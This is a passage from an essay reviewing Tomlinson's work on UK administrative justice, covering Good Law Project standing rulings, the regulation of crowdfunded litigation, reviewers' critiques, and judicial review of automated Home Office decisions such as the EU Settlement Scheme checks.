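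The Good Law Project's largest setback had a different cause, the rule that a claimant for judicial review needs "standing", meaning a sufficient interest in the matter. In 2022 the High Court refused it standing to challenge how ministers had filled senior posts during the pandemic. According to Guy, the court reasoned that the organisation's stated purposes were so broad that they would entitle it to bring any public law case. The Runnymede Trust, a racial equality organisation that sued alongside it, did have standing on one equality law ground.

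Mr Justice Swift followed that ruling in *Good Law Project Ltd v EHRC* (2026), a High Court case about the Equality and Human Rights Commission's guidance on single-sex toilets and changing rooms, and refused the Good Law Project standing. He accepted that it had a sincere interest in the subject, but the guidance did not directly affect it, and three individual claimants whose employers had changed which toilets they could use were already before the court. Bates Wells' *Case update Good Law Project Limited ors v EHRC* notes that two weeks earlier a court had also refused standing to Sex Matters, a charity on the opposite side of the same dispute. Judges were therefore not singling out the Good Law Project or its politics.

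Good Law Project's *EHRC guidance* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the Court of Appeal rejected the organisation's attempt to challenge the ruling on standing. The court gave the three individuals an oral hearing on whether they could appeal, and Good Law Project promptly asked the public to help pay for their case. A campaign group that loses standing can therefore still fund litigation if it finds a claimant affected by the decision being challenged. This is harder when a policy harms nobody in particular, as with many complaints about public appointments.

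Tomlinson remarked in 2019 that crowdfunding had very few public critics, but it has since gained some. Prospect's *Why crowdfunding legal cases is a recipe for disaster* argues that a group with plenty of donations and no active client can pursue a claim longer than is reasonable, because the risk of paying the other side's costs no longer deters it. This is a fair worry about the best-funded campaigns, but it hardly describes the typical claimant in Guy's study, who had about £8,000 and good reason to fear costs.

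### Regulation

Guy found many practices that an ethical code might improve. Of 349 completed pages, 114 had no updates, and the updates on another 125 stopped before the case ended. Many donors therefore could not learn from the page what had happened to their money. One campaign raised £114,101 to have the Coronavirus Act declared "null and void" without explaining how a court could overturn an Act of Parliament. But claimants usually write these pages themselves, so a code for lawyers would improve them only if it required a solicitor to check the appeal before accepting the money.

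The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, considered crowdfunding in a wider review of how people pay for litigation. Its final report is dated 2 June 2025, according to the council's *Litigation Funding* page. Smulian reports in *Civil Justice Council calls for regulation of crowdfunding litigation with separate regime* that the council wanted crowdfunding regulated, with separate rules where donors receive no financial reward, as in almost all judicial reviews. The Treasury and the Home Office were concerned that criminals might use unregulated crowdfunding to launder money, a risk Tomlinson did not discuss.

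Rules aimed only at specialist websites would miss some of the most important campaigns. The Good Law Project once raised money through CrowdJustice, but by October 2026 it was collecting donations for the toilets case on its own site. A code for lawyers would still apply there, so Tomlinson's proposal is worth keeping even if the council's becomes law.

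## Reviews, later scholarship and the question of automated decisions

The chapter on agile design most impressed the book's main reviewer, Michael Adler, who called it "something of a gem" in the *Journal of Law and Society* in February 2020. Adler is an emeritus professor of socio-legal studies at the University of Edinburgh and has written a book on benefit sanctions. His praise makes sense, since few public lawyers knew how HMCTS's design teams worked. He had more complaints about the other case studies.

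### Adler's objections

Adler was right to want the crowdfunding figures broken down. Tomlinson reports that crowdfunding platforms in the UK raised £666 million in 2013 and £3.2 billion in 2015, but these totals come from a study of the whole "alternative finance" industry. The £9.16 million that Guy later traced to judicial review pages on CrowdJustice is about 0.3% of the 2015 figure. The totals show that crowdfunding was growing fast, but they are not evidence that it was changing litigation.

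Adler also pointed out that judicial review does little about the many official decisions that are poor but lawful. If an assessor misjudges how far a PIP claimant can walk, the DWP may well reach the wrong answer without acting unlawfully, and the claimant's remedy is an appeal. Tomlinson would not dispute this, as he notes that tribunals hear many more challenges than the courts do. One ruling can still help people who never sue, as the 2017 PIP case did. Adler's objection is stronger as a criticism of the book's balance, because a third of its case studies concern a route that hardly any claimant will take. Tomlinson also asks in his first chapter whether crowdfunding leads to more judicial reviews, but never answers the question.

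Adler found it odd that HMCTS chose to start with benefits and immigration when putting appeals online. Tomlinson records both the "if we can do it there" reasoning behind the choice and the complex needs of benefit appellants, but he doesn't say whether the reasoning was sound. Starting with hard cases is a reasonable way to find a system's faults, but less reasonable when the people who run into those faults are disabled and waiting for money. The later record is mixed, since HMCTS gave up continuous online hearings for benefits but moved most immigration appeals online.

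Adler's remaining complaint, that the book doesn't use HMCTS's own progress reports, is overstated. Tomlinson cites the agency's *Reform Update* for autumn 2018, an evaluation of its video hearings, and its blog. But he uses the update only to show which tribunals would go first, so readers have to look elsewhere to find out how far the work had got by then.

### A sixth model replaced

Adler's most interesting response was to change his own theory. Three of its six models came from Mashaw, which Adler calls the bureaucratic, professional and legal models. Adler had added the other three, the managerial, consumerist and market models. The six differ in what makes a decision legitimate, whom officials answer to, and what a dissatisfied person can do.

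The differences are clearest for someone whose PIP claim the DWP has refused. Under the bureaucratic model, she would want a more senior official to check that the DWP had applied the rules accurately. Under the professional model she would want a second opinion on her health, and under the legal model an independent tribunal. A managerial department would answer for its decisions through performance targets and audits. A consumerist one would treat her as a customer and offer her a complaints procedure and perhaps compensation. In a market she could go to a competitor, but only the state provides PIP.

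Adler's review replaced the consumerist model with a "user" model. The two differ, because a customer complains about a bad form after it has caused her trouble, while a user tries out the draft. But HMCTS tested its prototypes on only a tiny number of appellants, and the rest encountered the finished service much as customers always had. Adler might have done better to keep the consumerist model and add the user model as a seventh.

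Real institutions mix these models, and one can partly displace another. The models help to state Tomlinson's main worry about agile design more clearly, namely that the user model will grow while the legal model, with its hearings and independent judges, shrinks.

### Other readers

Tomlinson thanks Adler, Carol Harlow and Maurice Sunkin in the acknowledgements, and praises Adler's models in the first chapter. Adler criticised the book anyway, so his review deserves more weight than the publisher's supporting material. Sunkin, a scholar of judicial review whom Tomlinson exempts from his complaint about unempirical research, wrote an endorsement. Harlow, an emerita professor at the London School of Economics, wrote the foreword. Her closing praise repeats, almost word for word, a sentence from the acknowledgements about what Tomlinson hoped the book would do.

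Harlow's foreword is still worth reading because her emphasis differs from Tomlinson's. She lists openness, fairness, the right to a hearing and several others as "hard-won values" that lawyers must be careful not to compromise. Tomlinson treats such values as political claims and offers a way of analysing arguments about them, rather than the defence of them that the foreword might lead readers to expect.

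The only other substantial review seems to be Rullo's *Corti online* (2021), in an Italian journal of digital politics, which discusses the book with three others on digital justice. Rullo calls Tomlinson's approach descriptive, in contrast to the prescriptive books by Richard Susskind and Daniela Piana. This is half right, because Tomlinson ends every case study with recommendations, but they are much more cautious than Susskind's plan for a system combining physical courts, virtual hearings and online courts.

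Rullo also makes the book sound more hopeful than it is. He describes the potential of the HMCTS programme, including its benefits for the public finances, but leaves out that Tomlinson called it a gamble. A mistranslation adds to this impression by making a deflating remark encouraging. Tomlinson wrote that digitalisation is "a new method, not a new end", where "end" means purpose. In Rullo's Italian this becomes "un nuovo inizio e non una nuova fine", a new beginning and not a new ending.

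Rullo's most useful point comes from Piana, who warns that corporations often control automated procedures and have the expertise and money to marginalise public bodies. Tomlinson says that technologists have no special authority over public institutions. But a company that understands a system better than the department that bought it can have a great deal of power without any authority, and Tomlinson writes little about suppliers in the book.

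### Automated decisions in the book

Piana's warning matters most where software makes the decision itself, a subject Tomlinson set aside in a footnote. He mentions it again briefly at the start of the design chapter, observing that civil servants have been introducing automated processes, like online tribunals, with little involvement from Parliament. He returns to it in the last three pages.

Philip Alston, the United Nations special rapporteur on extreme poverty, visited the UK in November 2018, while Tomlinson was finishing the book. Alston warned that automation put the human rights of the poorest people especially at risk. He also said that the technology did not inherently threaten those rights, because governments use it to carry out their political preferences, with good or bad results. Tomlinson takes a similar view when he compares technology to a new building material.

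The book's one worked example of automation is the EU Settlement Scheme, which the Home Office set up so that EU citizens and their families could stay in the UK after Brexit. Applicants had to show continuous residence, which meant not being abroad for more than six months in any 12-month period. Tomlinson explains that the Home Office checked this automatically against tax and welfare records, and that applicants who failed the check had to prove the result wrong. He discusses the scheme for about a page and concludes only that the subject is urgent.

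Tomlinson described the checks much more fully a year later in *Judicial Review Evidence in the Era of the Digital State*, an article for the journal *Public Law* (Tomlinson, Sheridan and Harkens, 2020). According to the article, an applicant first proved her identity with an app and then applied on a government website. The Home Office sent her name, date of birth and national insurance number to the DWP and the tax authority, where software searched their databases for matching records. The results went back to the Home Office, which used an algorithm it called its "business logic" to check for a continuous period of residence. The applicant then saw a pass, a partial pass or a fail.

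Failing the automated check did not mean refusal, because the applicant could still send more evidence to a human caseworker. For someone with years of steady payslips, the check removed the need to search through old paperwork. It presumably helped least the people with few official records, such as a woman who had spent two years looking after a parent without claiming benefits. She would learn that the check had not found enough evidence, but not which months were missing or whether it had matched her to the right records. The Home Office did not keep the automated checks, so nobody could find out later.

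### Proving that a computer was wrong

In the 2019 book, Tomlinson reassured readers that people would go on operating digital systems for the foreseeable future, but by 2020 he was less comfortable. Tomlinson and colleagues point out that when a decision is fully automated, an algorithm in effect replaces the official's mind and reasoning, which have traditionally been important evidence in a judicial review. A lawyer trying to show that an official acted unlawfully usually starts with the decision letter, but if no official has thought about the case, there may be no reasons to put in the letter.

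How the software reaches a decision can be hidden in several ways, which may overlap. A department may conceal it deliberately, to protect a supplier's trade secrets or to stop people gaming the system. If it does release the code, few lawyers can read it. Some systems are so complex that even the people who work with them can't explain a particular result. Tomlinson and colleagues concede, however, that it may be possible to examine an algorithm, whereas nobody can examine an official's mind. A well-documented system could therefore be easier to hold to account than a caseworker.

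How much an outsider can find out also depends on what she can observe. An applicant to the Settlement Scheme at least knew what information she had entered and what result she received. Tomlinson and colleagues cite research that found 53 councils in England and Wales using predictive analytics. Councils have used such systems for purposes such as detecting fraud and identifying families in need of support. The people assessed supply nothing at the start, and may hear of the system only after it has produced a result about them. The Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix, a database that graded people red, amber or green by the risk they were thought to pose to others, raised similar problems.

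Tomlinson and colleagues predict seven effects on judicial review, which an imaginary case can illustrate. Suppose the woman who cared for her parent argues that the residence check is unlawful because it disadvantages carers. Her lawyers would need records of how officials designed and tested the check, and new ways of finding facts, such as comparing many applicants' results. They would probably use data protection law to get information about her case, and ask the court to order the Home Office to disclose more. They would also need a computer scientist to explain what they received. The judge would have to decide how much she must prove about a system she can't see, and whether the usual judicial review procedure could handle the dispute.

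This gives new importance to Tomlinson's mild request that government publish its design research. In a challenge to an automated system, that research could be the best evidence that officials had noticed a problem and ignored it.

The article's most alarming claim is that parts of automated systems could become practically immune from judicial review. This seems plausible for an individual with a small case, because hardly anyone can afford judicial review already and experts would add to the cost. A determined organisation has a better chance. In August 2020 the Home Office withdrew an algorithm that sorted visa applications by risk, after campaigners began a judicial review over its use of nationality. The withdrawal meant that the campaigners did not have to prove in court how the whole system worked, but also that no judge ruled on whether it was lawful.

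### From framework to precaution

That visa algorithm is one of three case studies in *Experiments in Automating Immigration Systems*, a short book Tomlinson wrote with the Australian barrister Jack Maxwell (Maxwell and Tomlinson, 2022). They argue that Home Office systems were supposed to make decisions faster, cheaper and more accurate, but in practice exposed people to distress and disruption. According to the University of York's announcement, the other two cases are the Settlement Scheme and a voice recognition system used to detect fraud in English-language tests, and the book concludes that a "precautionary approach" is needed so that society can benefit from automation without exposing individuals to unacceptable risks.

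This is a firmer position than Tomlinson took in 2019. Precaution gives ministers guidance for when evidence is missing, which his 2019 framework does not. Someone must still decide which risks are unacceptable, and that is the kind of political judgement he had already described.

Tomlinson remained open to automation. In a March 2022 post, he and Maxwell wrote that government should try to gain its benefits for the whole of society and was best placed to lead efforts to make it fair, with journalists, charities, lawyers and researchers playing a crucial part. This view retains the functionalism of the earlier book, and it is generous to a department that had not kept the results of its own checks.

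*Administrative Law in the Digital World* (2023), a chapter that Tomlinson wrote with Jennifer Raso and Paul Daly for a handbook edited by Harlow, returns to the larger question of whether lawyers' concepts can survive. The three co-authors compare digital technology to the growth of the welfare state and to privatisation, and suggest that it may require scholars to question some foundations of their field.

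### Disclosure and legal safeguards

The Public Law Project, the charity where Tomlinson had directed research, took a more practical approach. In 2023 it launched Tracking Automated Government, a public register of the automated tools that public bodies use. The government also has a register, under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, where officials publish what each significant tool does and how staff use it. Ministers made the standard mandatory for central departments in 2024. This duty began as government policy rather than statute, so it is harder to enforce in court.

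Both registers help researchers and campaigners find out that a system exists, which is often the hardest step for people a council has assessed without their knowledge. They are less useful to the applicant with the failed residence check. She can learn from a published record how the check works in general, but not her own result, and if the department deletes that result, she cannot recover it from any register.

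The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened one important legal safeguard. Data protection law used to prohibit, with limited exceptions, significant decisions about a person that involved no meaningful human judgement. Organisations may now make many more such decisions, provided that they tell the person and let her comment, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive information such as health records, so a fully automated PIP decision would be more tightly restricted than a residence check based on tax records.

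These protections mostly help people after a decision, whereas Maxwell and Tomlinson's precautionary approach would put more weight on preventing the harm. They also depend on human review, and Tomlinson and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to be biased towards a computer's output, so a caseworker might simply confirm the result. The protections cover only decisions made without meaningful human involvement. A tool that labels a visa application as risky and passes it to an official could fall outside them, even if the label determines the outcome in practice.

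### Whether the four issues fit

The framework of evidence, politics, models and design works quite well for automated decisions, considering that Tomlinson did not apply it to them in any detail. Politics is the easiest part to apply, since someone has to choose what counts as a risky visa applicant, and that choice is political even when it is written in code. His advice to revise old models also looks sound, because lawyers are used to asking what reasons a decision-maker had, and it isn't obvious who the decision-maker is when three public bodies exchange data and an algorithm produces a result.

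In 2019 Tomlinson mostly treated evidence as something researchers had neglected to collect, and he hoped digital systems would make collection easier because they generate so much data. The Settlement Scheme is a counterexample, because officials decided not to keep the individual checks. A researcher who arrived a year later to study its mistakes could not have recovered them, however good her methods. Officials therefore have to decide what evidence an automated system will keep before the software is built.

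The framework is also written from the viewpoint of someone studying a whole system. That suits a civil servant or an academic, but a person with a failed check needs to know who must prove what, and how she can get the proof. Tomlinson and colleagues had to turn to the law of evidence for this. A fifth issue, on how an individual can show that a decision about her is wrong, would have been useful in the book even for the paper-based decisions of 2019.
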